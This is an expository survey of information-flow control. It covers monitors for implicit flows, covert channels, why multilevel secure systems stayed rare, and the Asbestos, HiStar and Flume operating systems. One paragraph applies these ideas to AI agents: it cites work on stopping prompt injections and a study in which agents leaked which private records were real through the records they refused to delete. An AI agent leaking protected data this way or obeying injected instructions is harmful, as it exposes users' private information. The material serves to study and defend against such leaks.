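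### Remedies and the programs they stop

Fenton's own solution was the data mark machine, an abstract computer that gives each variable a fixed label and keeps another label for the current point in the program. In Denning's description, the machine joins the condition's label to the program point's label when it enters a conditional, and restores the old label when it leaves. It skips any assignment that would put information into a variable whose label doesn't allow it.

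If *t* is public, the machine skips "t := false" when *h* is true, and *out* ends up false for either value of *h*. If *t* is secret, the machine skips "out := false", and *out* always ends up true. Fenton proved that with fixed labels this is enough to stop all implicit flows. But it also interferes with programs that reuse a variable:

```
temp := salary
payroll := temp
temp := 0
public := temp
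```

If *temp* is secret, the machine skips the last line, even though *temp* contains only a zero by then. If *temp* is public, the machine skips the first line and the payroll entry comes out wrong. Error messages can leak secrets too. Denning pointed out that a program could reveal a secret number by deliberately committing that many violations, which the program's owner could then count in the log. Hiding the violations prevents this but makes debugging harder.

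Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed another method for labels that can change. If a variable's label rises inside a conditional, the machine restores both its old label and its old value afterwards. In the example, *t* goes back to true, so *out* ends up false whatever *h* is. But a program can't then use a secret condition to choose a value for later, unless the variable was already secret:

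```
rate := 20
if salary > 200000 then rate := 40
send rate to the payroll office
```

The payroll office may see salaries, so this program is harmless. The restoring machine nevertheless resets the rate to 20 for everyone.

Later researchers proposed stopping the program instead of silently changing its results. Under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, the monitor stops a program before it assigns to a public variable inside a secret conditional. When *h* is true, the example stops at "t := false", so it never reaches the end with *out* equal to true. The payroll program also stops, but only for people who earn more than 200,000. Its programmer can avoid this by marking *rate* as secret before the conditional, but has to know in advance to do so.

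Permissive upgrade lets the assignment go ahead and marks the variable as partially leaked, meaning it might still be public in a run that took the other path. The monitor stops the program only if a later condition depends on that variable, so the payroll program can now finish. But if the programmer adds a line that sends the payroll office a reminder when the rate is 40, the monitor stops the program again for high earners, although nobody outside the office would learn anything from the reminder.

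Both rules stop the example if *h* is true and let it finish if *h* is false, so an observer who notices the difference still learns *h*. They guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The exact definition matters for programs that produce output as they run. Russo and Sabelfeld note that an earlier proof for one monitor used a definition under which every run that never ends is secure, even if the program first published all its secrets. They proved a stronger guarantee, which ignores only leaks through whether the program makes progress.

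### Checking in advance or while the program runs

With fixed labels, checking a program as it runs blocks less than checking it beforehand. In *From dynamic to static and back*, Sabelfeld and Russo showed that, for a simple programming language, a run-time monitor can guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, as a static check in the style of Denning and Denning does. The monitor is also strictly more permissive, because code that doesn't run can't trigger it. For example, it would let the program with two contradictory conditions run.

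Russo and Sabelfeld proved that this advantage disappears when labels can change. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions don't depend on later commands or on the branches a program doesn't take. No such monitor can enforce noninterference and also leave alone every program that a standard flow-sensitive analysis accepts.

Two harmless variants of the example, A and B, show why. Both end by publishing *out*. In A, the first conditional does nothing when *h* is true, so *out* always ends up false. In B, the second conditional does nothing, so *out* always ends up true. The static analysis accepts both, so a monitor that is at least as permissive must let A publish false and B publish true. The leaky program takes the same steps as A when *h* is false and the same steps as B when *h* is true. The monitor cannot distinguish it from the harmless variant in either case, so it lets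 the leaky program publish *h*.

A hybrid monitor solves the problem by adding some static analysis. When a program reaches a conditional, the monitor also examines the branch not taken and raises the labels of variables that this branch might have changed. In the example, *t* and then *out* become secret whatever the value of *h*. Denning proposed a similar method in 1976, in which a compiler inserts the extra label changes into the program. Hybrid monitors partly avoid the difficulty that Sabelfeld and Myers raised, because they can do some of the analysis before the program runs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that such monitors can accept more programs than the static analysis and still guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference. They can't be exact, though, because the halting problem argument also applies to the code they examine.

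### Covert channels and the price of closing them

A program's running time, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation can all carry information to an observer, but labels on variables and files don't cover them. Denning and Denning left such covert channels to other mechanisms, but suggested labeling some of the system's own records, such as which files are locked, so that the ordinary flow rules apply to them. They cited Lipner's conclusion that closing the running-time channel is difficult at best and may be impossible when programs share resources.

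Sharing also makes computers efficient. Suppose Secret and Unclassified programs share 100 gigabytes of disk space. A Secret program can fill the disk to signal a 1 and free some space to signal a 0, and an Unclassified program can read each signal by trying to create a file. Giving each level a fixed 50 gigabytes closes this channel. But if the Secret programs need 60 gigabytes and the Unclassified ones need 10, the Secret programs run out of space while 40 gigabytes sit unused. Giving each level fixed turns on the processor wastes time in the same way, because a busy program can't use an idle level's turns.

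Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many covert channels are inherent in how systems divide resources among security levels, and that other ways of dividing them would be somewhat less efficient. They doubted that even these alternatives would produce a general-purpose processor that was both practical and secure for several levels at once. Using a separate computer for each level eliminates covert channels between levels, but people then have to carry data between machines by hand.

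Developers often slowed the channels down instead, by adding delays or noise. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure systems, treated channels under one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At that rate, a Trojan horse could send a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes. Noise doesn't help much against an attacker who can wait. Proctor and Neumann considered a channel that carries a thousandth of a bit per second and has a one-in-four chance of getting each bit wrong. An attacker would need about five hours to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question with 99 percent certainty. Proctor and Neumann thought most installations should tolerate no covert channels, though they allowed exceptions, such as tactical data that stops being secret before it could leak.

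### Explicit secrecy

Systems that track only explicit flows need a weaker promise than noninterference, and explicit secrecy states it precisely. Take one run of a program and write down the operations it performed, in order, leaving out the conditions that led to them. The result is a straight-line program f with no choices in it. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if f meets the definition of noninterference:

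if m₁ =ᴸ m₂, then f(m₁) =ᴸ f(m₂)

When *h* is true, the example performs "t := true", "out := true" and "t := false". These leave *out* true whatever *h* is, so the run passes. When *h* is false, it performs "t := true", "out := true" and "out := false". These leave *out* false whatever *h* is, so that run passes too. The program therefore satisfies explicit secrecy even though *out* always equals *h*.

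A system that enforces only explicit secrecy gives up all protection against what an observer can learn from which operations ran. That can amount to the whole secret:

```
count := 0
while count < salary do count := count + 1
```

Each run satisfies explicit secrecy because every operation adds one to a public number, yet *count* ends up equal to the salary. An honest programmer is unlikely to write a loop like this by accident, but an attacker can rewrite any program to copy secrets this way, so explicit secrecy offers little protection against malicious code.

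For AI agents, Costa and colleagues combine explicit secrecy with safety properties, which are rules that a monitor can enforce by examining a single run, such as a ban on sending messages from an untrusted context. They argue that this combination is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. But agents can also leak information through their choice of operations. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up a mixture of real and invented private records, and the records an agent refused to delete revealed which ones were real.

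## Why did multilevel secure systems remain rare?

A multilevel secure system holds data at several classifications and serves users with different clearances at the same time. By the early 1980s the American military had a model for such systems, Bell-LaPadula, and a working example in the labeled version of Multics. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that a 1972 study for the Air Force estimated that doing without such systems cost $100 million a year. The Pentagon tried to create a commercial market for them, but very few people bought them.

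### The Orange Book

At first the Pentagon paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. A new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated products free of charge and listed those that passed. It published its criteria in August 1983 as the Orange Book, named for the colour of its cover, and they became a Defense Department standard in December 1985.

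The centre's chief scientist at the time describes the drafting in Schaefer, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The first draft, from 1982, named a system that its authors expected to fit each class:

| Class | Main additional demand | Expected example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in, and owners can restrict access to files | Unix |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | RACF, an add-on for IBM mainframes |
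| B1 | Labels and mandatory rules cover a defined set of users and files | Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | The rules cover everything users can reach, and developers search for covert channels | Multics |
| B3 | A separate, well-structured core enforces the rules | A redesign of Multics that nobody completed |
| A1 | A formal proof shows that the design satisfies the security model | Honeywell's SCOMP |

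Even A1 required a proof only about the design. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria dropped a further class, which would have required proofs about the program code, because nobody could yet meet it.

The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to add labels to their existing products, find customers, and then move on to the higher classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. The evaluations in Lipner's table for 1984 to 1998 total 76. Only 15 were at B2 or higher, and some of those 15 were of new versions of products that had already passed.

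SCOMP began in the mid-1970s as a communications processor for the redesigned Multics. Honeywell launched it in 1983, and it became the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its successor, the XTS-300, reached only B3 because it came without the formal proofs needed for A1. Blacker, a series of encryption devices, entered service in 1989. In 1994 Blacker was still the only communications security device with an A1 rating, and few organisations used it, according to Ross Anderson's 2007 textbook chapter *Multilevel Security*.

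High assurance was expensive, though the only precise figure is lower than these results might suggest. One project estimated that it added 26 percent to development labour hours, according to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 article by security engineer Rick Smith. The estimate excludes any losses from reaching the market late.

### Labels that rise and stay up

ADEPT-50's users had trouble with labels long before anyone evaluated products. Schaefer travelled to the Pentagon every week in 1967 and 1968 to help military users move classified databases onto the system. Their worst problem was that files they had created or changed became inaccessible once they closed them. The high-water mark raised the file's label, and by Schaefer's account the system also limited access to people who were on the access lists of all the files used in the session. That list soon shrank to one person,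 so users couldn't share a file even with the colleague they were writing it for.

Developers later met the same difficulty with compartmented mode workstations, which let intelligence analysts work on data at several levels in different windows. Anderson considers one design that used floating labels a failure, because the labels either rose too far too fast or, if they rose more slowly, missed some leaks.

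Fixed labels also left people with overclassified documents. If an analyst removed every secret from a Top Secret report, the report stayed Top Secret, because the system tracked where the text came from but could not determine whether the remaining text was harmless. Relying on the analyst's edits was also unsafe, since word processors often keep deleted text inside the file.

Military classifications don't always follow the lattice, either. Anderson describes a Confidential navigation system that contains a Secret gyroscope, so the whole has a lower label than one of its parts. The join of the parts' labels can also be too low for the whole. Officials might release any single satellite photograph, while the full collection would reveal what the satellites can do and what the government has been watching. A person who understands the material has to set such labels and change them when circumstances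 change. Before a military operation, for example, the location of food supplies can become secret.

### Working across levels

Bell-LaPadula lets a Low program send data to a High one but forbids a reply, so the Low program can't tell whether its data arrived or whether it should slow down because the receiver is overloaded. Some organisations accepted this. Anderson quotes a former NSA chief scientist who compared sending data this way to prayer, where "you do not expect an individual acknowledgement of each prayer".

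Others accepted a small leak in exchange for reliable delivery. The US Naval Research Laboratory built the Pump, a device between a Low system and a High one. It stores messages from the Low system and acknowledges them at partly random times, which limits how much a High program can signal to the Low system by varying its speed.

Ordinary software often failed on multilevel systems because its developers had never considered labels. Anderson gives the example of a licence server, a program that checks whether a company has paid for enough copies of an application. When a High user starts the application, it contacts the server, and the operating system raises the server's label to High. Low users can then no longer reach the server, so they can't start the application, even though blocking them protects no important secret. The administrator can run a second server, which breaks the licence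 terms, find a server that supports labels, or let people use the application at only one level.

Email was harder still, since people constantly reply to, forward and quote messages from different levels. The Naval Research Laboratory tested a multilevel mail system in its Military Message Experiment. According to Lipner, a system based on Bell-LaPadula proved almost unusable for this work, and people found it hard to use securely. A US Air Force survey that Anderson cites found that many sites had installed multilevel systems but didn't use their multilevel features.

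Databases raised the question of what to tell users who aren't cleared for a record. Suppose a High user assigns a secret cargo of missiles to a ship bound for Iran. A Low user who sees an empty ship may try to load it with something else. If the database refuses, it reveals that something is there. The American solution was to store two records for one ship:

| Reader's level | Cargo | Destination |
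|---|---|---|
| Secret | Missiles | Iran |
| Unclassified | Engine spares | Cyprus |

Somebody then has to invent the cover story and keep it plausible. It can still fail, for instance if a Low user tries to add a container of ammunition for Cyprus. British systems answered "classified" instead. This made the software simpler and avoided mistakes with cover stories, but people tended to need the highest clearance to get their work done. Giving everyone that clearance removes much of the reason for having a multilevel system.

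### Trusted programs

In the 1972 study, the code that enforces security was meant to be small enough to analyse and test completely. But some parts of a system have to work at every level. A scheduler, which decides which program runs next, works poorly if it has access to only one level's programs. If it has access to all of them, its decisions can carry information from High to Low. Schaefer recalls that the developers of several kernels, including SCOMP's, ended up with processes like this. They couldn't prove that these processes obeyed the flow rules, even when the processes met their specifications.

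Researchers responded partly by changing their vocabulary. They began calling systems "trusted" instead of "secure", and they replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", which covers every component whose failure could break the security policy. Schaefer considers this last term vague and thinks that adopting it led developers to abandon the demand for simplicity. According to Anderson, memory management, utilities, the window system and database software then became part of the trusted base, which made evaluation more expensive and its result less convincing.

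Other trusted programs existed because the work itself required information to move to lower classification levels. Satellites and analysts produce highly classified intelligence, and field units need targets from it on radios cleared for Secret or lower. Smith points out in Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* that the rules allow information to flow only in the opposite direction. Developers therefore installed privileged programs that bypassed the rules and downgraded the data. This left a vital part of the military's work dependent on programs exempt from the carefully verified mechanism it had paid for.

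Some sites had an operator inspect every file before releasing it to a lower network, but this didn't solve the problem. Security officers said some operators began approving everything, partly out of boredom and partly to keep messages moving. Even an attentive operator can't see data that a malicious program has hidden in the pixels of a photograph.

McLean had objected that real systems would have to violate the model somewhere, and Lipner notes that critics thought such exceptions undermined its guarantee. The rules still had some value because they constrained every program that was not exempt, but evaluating them revealed little about the exceptions, where much of the risk lay.

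### A computer for each level

As computers became cheaper, organisations could avoid most of these problems by buying extra machines. Smith writes that sites whose staff worked at a couple of security levels found it cheaper to put two computers on every desk than to deploy a multilevel system. Much of the military built a separate network for each level and cleared everyone on a network for all the data it carried. Staff moved files up to a higher network on disks or tapes.

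Separate networks didn't suit intelligence agencies, which use many compartments. Ten compartments give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations at each level, too many to build a network for each. Separate networks also didn't solve overclassification. A Confidential file on a Secret network is as hard to send to a colleague cleared only for Confidential as it was on a multilevel system, because it is hard to show that no Secret information has been added to the file.

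The Royal Air Force tried to manage all its stores, from boot polish to nuclear bombs, with one system for 80 bases. The project ran from 1989 to 1999 and cost £500 million. Its designers used two databases, one Restricted and one Secret, with a pump between them. Then the Cold War ended, the classification rules eased, and almost all the remaining Secret information was static, such as manuals for bombs no longer kept at the bases. To save money, the RAF put this information on a CD locked in a safe. Anderson counts the project among the expensive disasters of multilevel logistics, but he also blames constantly changing requirements, so the £500 million can't be attributed to labels alone.

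### Bad products or a bad market?

Anderson gives mainly practical and economic reasons why multilevel secure systems remained rare. Vendors built them in small numbers and to military standards, and administrators needed special training to run them. Ordinary products, meanwhile, improved through feedback from millions of users. Most commercial buyers gained too little protection from multilevel systems to justify the price.

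Schaefer puts more of the blame on how the government evaluated and bought products. When the criteria were unclear, evaluators had to agree on an interpretation, which could take weeks to years. Each interpretation tended to add requirements, even for products already under evaluation. Some vendors waited so long that their hardware became obsolete and they gave up. By the time a product passed, the vendor was often selling a version several releases newer.

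Procurement made this worse. After Multics earned its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to require a B2 system in a purchase. The procurement officer refused because only Multics could qualify, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Other buyers demanded A1 for systems that needed only B1 because their users were all cleared for nearly everything on the machine. One buyer asked for A2, a class that didn't exist in the published criteria.

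Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, sees a wider neglect of assurance. Neumann helped design Multics, which from 1965 had tools to prevent buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Neither the computer industry nor government buyers took much notice. Overflow protection doesn't raise users' labels or stop them from sharing files, so its neglect supports the view that there was no market demand for assurance.

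IBM's RACF was supposed to be the model C2 product, but in 1984 it received only a C1 rating. Lipner and Schaefer give different reasons, but in both accounts speed again mattered more than the rating. Lipner recalls that RACF didn't ensure that new files were free of old data, while Schaefer says that IBM's customers wanted to be able to turn off the audit records.

Evaluation doesn't fully explain why multilevel secure systems remained rare. ADEPT-50's users were struggling with labels 15 years before the Orange Book. Vendors also put up with the same centre and its slow interpretations when they expected to sell the product anyway. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, and Lipner's table shows 32 completed C2 evaluations by 1998. These systems had no mandatory labels, and most were the vendors' standard products.

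There were also 28 evaluations at B1, so buyers could get approved systems with labels, but the Air Force survey suggests that many buyers left the labels unused. At the higher classes, Digital Equipment cancelled its evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, and then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

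Slow evaluation and clumsy procurement probably explain much of why the best systems were few, late and expensive, but not why people avoided labels on systems they already had. The difficulty of working with labels explains that better. Consistent with this, the exception was intelligence analysts, who kept buying multilevel workstations because their daily work combined material from many compartments. The two causes also reinforced each other. A quicker, cheaper process might have put more systems into use, and developers might then have fixed some of what users disliked. Even within the centre, Schaefer couldn't persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product on its own approved list.

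### What survives

Orange Book evaluations ended in 2000, after an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced them. In 2014, Lipner found one system from the higher classes still on the market, a descendant of SCOMP sold by BAE Systems. Oracle's Trusted Solaris and SELinux, a set of security controls for Linux that the NSA developed, also had mandatory labels, but he saw little sign of their use outside specialised national security work.

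Many more people run SELinux without its multilevel mode. In ordinary use, SELinux gives each process and file a type, and a table lists which types of process may use which types of file. An attacker who takes over a web server can't automatically control the other services on the machine. This is mandatory control, but it avoids label creep because a process doesn't acquire the labels of what it reads.

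Microsoft made a similar choice when it added integrity levels to Windows Vista. Most files are Medium, while the web browser and whatever it downloads are Low, and a Low process can't modify anything above its level. Biba's strict policy would also stop a Medium process from reading a Low file. Microsoft left that rule out, so people can open their downloads normally. The default settings also let a Low process read most files, so malware in the browser may be able to steal a user's documents even though it can't alter them.

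Guards, which check data as it passes between networks at different levels, remain closest to the original purpose. Smith regards guards and multilevel servers as the technology's main successes. In one case, planners wrote plans for American troop movements at a high classification and released them to lower levels as orders, and a guard examined each record before release. The records had a fixed format, so the guard's designers could write rules for each field. By 2007 guards also handled email, chat and streaming media, where such rules are much harder to write.

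In his review, Neumann asks whether a more ambitious system is still possible. He calls himself a conservative optimist and prints a pessimistic statement by Bellovin alongside his own view. He argues that the Orange Book relied too heavily on software and assumed that attackers couldn't compromise the hardware. He would start again with CHERI, a processor design from SRI and Cambridge in which the hardware checks which memory a program may use. He considers the cost of multilevel security prohibitive across the open internet but potentially manageable inside a closed, controlled environment. CHERI could make a trusted program much harder to subvert, but somebody would still have to decide what that program may release.

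## Did letting applications create their own labels make the systems usable?

On a military system, a security officer defined the labels and decided which programs could remove them. That doesn't suit a website whose thousands of customers each need a separate label. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, proposed letting data owners set and relax the rules for their own data. Operating-system researchers developed the idea into decentralized information-flow control (DIFC), in which applications create their own labels and decide when to lift them. Between 2005 and 2007 they tried it in three systems, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume.

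### Owners and readers

In Myers and Liskov's model, a label lists the owners of a piece of data, meaning the people or groups it came from, and the readers that each owner allows. For example:

{Ann: Ben, Carl; Dora: Carl, Eve}

Only Carl may read this data, because only he is on both lists. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps all the owners of both. If Ann is an owner of both pieces, her list for the result contains only the readers she allowed for both.

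A program running with Ann's authority may add Eve to Ann's list, and then Eve can read the data too, but the program can't change Dora's list. Some labels contain only a single set of readers, like those on the three documents that nobody could read once someone had combined them. These labels don't record who imposed which restriction, so a system that uses them can't let one owner lift her own restriction and leave the others in place.

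Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study. Researchers want to analyse patients' records with a statistics package from an outside supplier, who also has a private database to protect.

| Step | Label afterwards |
|---|---|
| The hospital holds a patient's record | {patient: patient, hospital} |
| A program that the patient trusts removes identifying details | {researchers: patient, researchers} |
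| The researchers let the supplier's package read the data | {researchers: researchers, supplier} |
| The package combines it with the supplier's database | {researchers: researchers, supplier; supplier: supplier} |
| The package lifts the supplier's restriction on the result | {researchers: researchers, supplier} |
| The researchers publish | no restrictions |

The package can read the patients' data but can't pass it on, because only the researchers can change their part of the label. The supplier doesn't have to reveal his database either. But the labels don't show that the results are safe to publish, so the researchers have to make sure the study has enough patients to hide each individual.

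Myers and Liskov, like Denning and Denning, intended most checking to happen at compile time, so programmers have to write their applications in a language with label annotations. The three operating systems instead attach labels to whole processes or threads, so they can confine programs written in any language.

### Asbestos: one server, many users

In 2005, Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, described a new operating system in which any process can create a compartment. The process that creates a compartment gets the right to declassify data in it, and can pass this right to others. Every process has a send label, which records what data it may have seen, and a receive label, which sets the most it may accept. Leaving out some options, process P may send a message to process Q only if

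send(P) ≤ receive(Q)

and when the message arrives, Asbestos updates Q's send label:

send(Q) after the message = send(Q) ⊔ send(P)

Send labels therefore float upwards, as labels did in IX. Q's send label doesn't rise for any compartment that Q has the right to declassify.

With floating labels, a web server process that handles a request from Alice and then one from Bob picks up both their labels and can no longer reply to either. Giving each user a separate process solves this but takes a lot of memory. Asbestos instead divides one process into many event processes, each with its own labels and its own copies of whatever memory it changes. The kernel's record of an event process takes 44 bytes, compared with at least 320 for an ordinary process.

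The researchers built a web server in which the code that produces pages is untrusted. If Bob exploits a bug in that code and asks the database for every customer's record, a trusted program in front of the database sends each row as a separate message, labeled with its owner. The kernel drops Alice's row because the event process working for Bob can't accept her label. Bob's code can't find out how many rows it missed. For users who want a public profile, the server has special workers that can declassify only the data of the user they are currently serving. A bug in one of these workers can expose too much of that user's data, but not anyone else's.

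A session that keeps one user's data in memory between requests took about 1.5 pages of memory, or 6 kilobytes, so 10,000 users would need about 60 megabytes. A session that was handling a request took up to eight more pages. Efstathopoulos and colleagues compared the server's speed with that of Apache, a standard web server, running on Linux. For a test service that returned a short string of characters, the median response times were:

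| Server | Median response time |
|---|---|
| Apache, with the service built in | 1.0 milliseconds |
| Apache, with a new process for each request | 3.4 milliseconds |
| Asbestos, one session | 1.9 milliseconds |
| Asbestos, 1,000 sessions | 3.4 milliseconds |

Neither version of Apache isolated users from each other or checked who they were in this test. With 10,000 sessions, Asbestos handled about half as many connections per second as the slower version of Apache, partly because every user added two entries to the labels of some trusted programs. At 10,000 sessions these labels had more than 20,000 entries, so the kernel took longer to process them.

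These are good results for a prototype. But the researchers argued from the design that Asbestos would limit the damage from software flaws, and did not test this with bugs in real applications. Their argument also assumed that several large components worked correctly, including all the networking software.

### HiStar: Unix without a trusted Unix

Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, wanted less code to trust. Their 2006 system kept Asbestos's style of labels but reduced the kernel to six types of object:

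- Segments hold data, like files.
- Threads run code.
- Address spaces define which segments a thread can use as memory.
- Containers hold links to other objects, like directories.
- Gates let a thread enter another program at a fixed point and use some of that program's privileges.
- Devices connect the machine to the outside world, for example to a network.

In HiStar, every object has a label, and only threads can change theirs after creation. A thread has to request the change, and a second label, its clearance, limits how high the first can go. If a thread tries to read something more secret than its current label allows, HiStar blocks the read instead of raising the label automatically.

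An ordinary library of about 10,000 lines, outside the kernel, builds files, processes and the other familiar parts of Unix from the six types of object. An attacker who exploits a bug in the library gets only the privileges of the thread that was running it. There is no superuser. An administrator controls the container at the top of the hierarchy, so he can delete a user's objects to free up space, but this doesn't let him read them.

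The main example is ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. A scanner has to read private files, and its update program has to use the network, so on Linux the scanner could pass the files to the update program, which could send them to an attacker. On HiStar, a 110-line program called wrap creates a new label for the scan and starts the scanner with it. The scanner and any program it starts can then communicate with the network or the update program only through wrap, which reports the result to the user. If wrap is correct, the rest of ClamAV can leak the files only through covert channels, even if it is malicious. To limit that leakage, wrap stops the scanner after a set time.

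HiStar's kernel has 15,200 lines of C. Zeldovich and colleagues put this at about 45 percent less than Asbestos's kernel, which would therefore have about 28,000. They compared HiStar with Linux and OpenBSD on identical machines:

| Task | HiStar | Linux | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a 100-megabyte file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s | 21.2 s |
| Download a 100-megabyte file | 9.1 s | 9.0 s | 9.0 s |
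| Compile the HiStar kernel | 6.2 s | 4.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Start a small program the usual Unix way | 1.35 ms | 0.18 ms | 0.18 ms |

On HiStar, running the scanner inside wrap didn't change how long a scan took. Starting a program was slow because the library needed 317 system calls to do it, compared with nine on Linux. A faster method designed for HiStar took 0.47 milliseconds, but programs had to be written to use it.

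The researchers got a compiler, a debugger, a web browser and a remote login program to run on HiStar, in many cases with little or no change to their code. However, some features of Unix leak information. Unix records when someone last read a file, so a program with secret data could send a signal by reading public files in a pattern. HiStar doesn't record these times. It also lets the creator of a label decide whether labeled programs may reveal that they have finished, that they need more disk space, or what they have named the files they create. File names can reveal a lot, and the researchers recommended allowing programs to reveal them only where the concern was accidental disclosure.

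### Flume: labels on top of Linux

Users of a new operating system have to give up the hardware support and regular updates of an established one. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, a system that adds DIFC to Linux instead of replacing it. Flume stops a confined process from making most system calls directly. The process sends its requests to a monitor, which checks the labels and makes the calls on its behalf. Other programs on the machine run as before.

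Flume's labels are sets of tags, and a tag is a random identifier that an application uses for one kind of data. Each process *p* has a secrecy label S(p), containing the tags of private data it may have received, and an integrity label I(p), containing the tags with which all its inputs have been endorsed. Each tag *t* has two capabilities, or transferable rights. The capability t⁺ lets a process add *t* to its labels, and t⁻ lets it remove *t*. Any process can create a tag, and it receives both capabilities for that tag.

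To protect his files, Bob creates a tag *b*, gives everyone b⁺ and keeps b⁻. Any program can then add *b* to its secrecy label and read the files, but only programs that Bob gives b⁻ can send the data out of the system.

Write D(p) for the tags for which *p* has both capabilities. A message from *p* to *q* is safe if

S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q)

and

I(q) − D(q) ⊆ I(p) ∪ D(p)

Without the D terms, these are the rules of Bell-LaPadula and Biba. The D terms let a process ignore any tag that it could remove before sending the message and put back afterward.

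Suppose a web application holds pages for Alice, with tag *a*, and for Bob, with tag *b*. When Bob logs in, a small trusted launcher receives b⁻ and starts an untrusted worker to produce his page. The launcher has S = {b} and D = {b}. The worker has S = {b} and no tags in D. Anything outside Flume, such as a browser, has empty labels. The secrecy rule then gives:

| Message | S(p) − D(p) | S(q) ∪ D(q) | Safe? |
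|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's page to the worker | {b} | {b} | Yes |
| Alice's page to the worker | {a} | {b} | No |
| Worker to the launcher | {b} | {b} | Yes |
| Launcher to Bob's browser | {} | {} | Yes |
| Worker straight to the network | {b} | {} | No |

Every process has a⁺, so a faulty worker could add *a* to its label and read Alice's page. Its label would then be {a, b}, which isn't a subset of {b}, so the launcher couldn't receive anything from it and the worker couldn't show Alice's data to Bob.

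People can also combine private data under these rules. To arrange a meeting, Bob starts a program with both tags and b⁻. The program compares the two calendars, removes *b*, and writes a few possible times to a file labeled {a}. Bob can't send that file out of the system, because it contains information from Alice's calendar. Alice reads the file, chooses a time, and uses a similar program to tell Bob, so each reveals only the times they chose to offer.

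Flume silently drops unsafe messages, because reporting that it had blocked one could leak information about the receiver's label. This makes programs hard to debug. To reduce the problem, Krohn and colleagues gave every open file, pipe or network connection an endpoint with its own labels. A process sets these labels when it sets up the connection, and it can declassify data only through endpoints it has marked for this. Flume can safely report why it rejected an endpoint, because the reason depends only on the process's own labels and capabilities.

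### Moving an existing wiki to Flume

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on MoinMoin, a program for running wikis (websites that their users can edit). Its 91,000 lines of code included 41 places that checked whether a user could read a page and 19 that checked whether a user could change one, so a programmer could easily forget a check. Public records listed at least five recent bugs that let users bypass these checks.

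The Flume version needed about 1,000 lines of new code for the launcher and changes to about 1,000 existing lines, mostly in the code for logging in, permissions and files. The version of MoinMoin the researchers started from had three of the five bugs, one of them in a feature they had switched off. They confirmed that the other two were still in the code but no longer revealed private data. This is stronger evidence than the researchers had for Asbestos or HiStar, though it comes from two bugs in one program.

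The work also uncovered an undocumented leak. In the original wiki, a user named Bob could try to create a page called "ReasonsToFireBob", and if he failed, he knew a secret page with that name existed. Flume's rules forced the researchers to fix this.

Integrity labels guarantee by default that no plug-in has altered the page a user sees, which the original wiki, MoinMoin, couldn't do. Plug-ins are add-on programs from other suppliers. The launcher accepts pages only from workers with an integrity tag that covers the standard code. A worker has to drop that tag to load a plug-in, and the launcher then can't receive the worker's output. A site can allow one supplier's plug-ins on particular pages by using a separate tag for them.

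The Flume version of MoinMoin could deliver 18.8 pages per second, 43 percent fewer than the original's 33.2, and it handled 34 percent fewer edits per second. A single reader waited 156 milliseconds for a page instead of 117. Most of the delay came from sending system calls through the monitor, which made many of them 4 to 35 times slower. Python, the language MoinMoin is written in, made many of these calls because it tried to open hundreds of files for every page, most of which didn't exist. A version of Flume built into the kernel would probably have been faster.

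Flume added about 21,500 lines of trusted code to Linux, which also has to be trusted. An attacker who gets superuser privileges on the underlying Linux system can bypass Flume. HiStar avoids this with a much smaller trusted base, but Flume let Krohn and colleagues use an unmodified standard web server and unmodified Python.

### Why floating labels leak

HiStar and Flume make processes request label changes because floating labels can carry information. Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, illustrate this with two cooperating processes. The sender has read a secret with tag *t*. The receiver has an empty label and is meant to learn two bits of the secret, 01, without picking up the tag.

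1. The receiver starts two helpers, one for each bit, and assumes that both bits are 0.
2. The sender sends a message to the first helper, because the first bit is 0. That helper's label rises to {t}.
3. The sender does nothing about the second bit, because it is 1.
4. After a fixed time, any helper that hasn't received a message tells the receiver to change its bit to 1. The second helper can do this because its label is still empty.

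The receiver now has 01, and its label is still empty. The absence of a message conveys the information, so the system has nothing to label, as with the assignment that never happened in Fenton's program.

With more helpers, the processes can send more bits at once. Because Asbestos creates event processes very quickly, Krohn and Tromer estimated that this channel could leak kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second, compared with over four minutes at the Orange Book's acceptable rate.

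The estimate applies only where helpers may accept the tag. The Asbestos web server mostly avoids this by setting receive labels that block other users' data. Efstathopoulos and colleagues had already described the channel, which they considered inherent in any system that checks changing labels at run time. They suggested limiting how fast programs can create processes.

Flume is a counterexample, because each helper has to choose its label before it can detect whether a message is coming. If it adds *t*, it can receive the message but can't write to the receiver. If it doesn't add *t*, it never gets the message. Either way, what it sends to the receiver doesn't depend on the secret.

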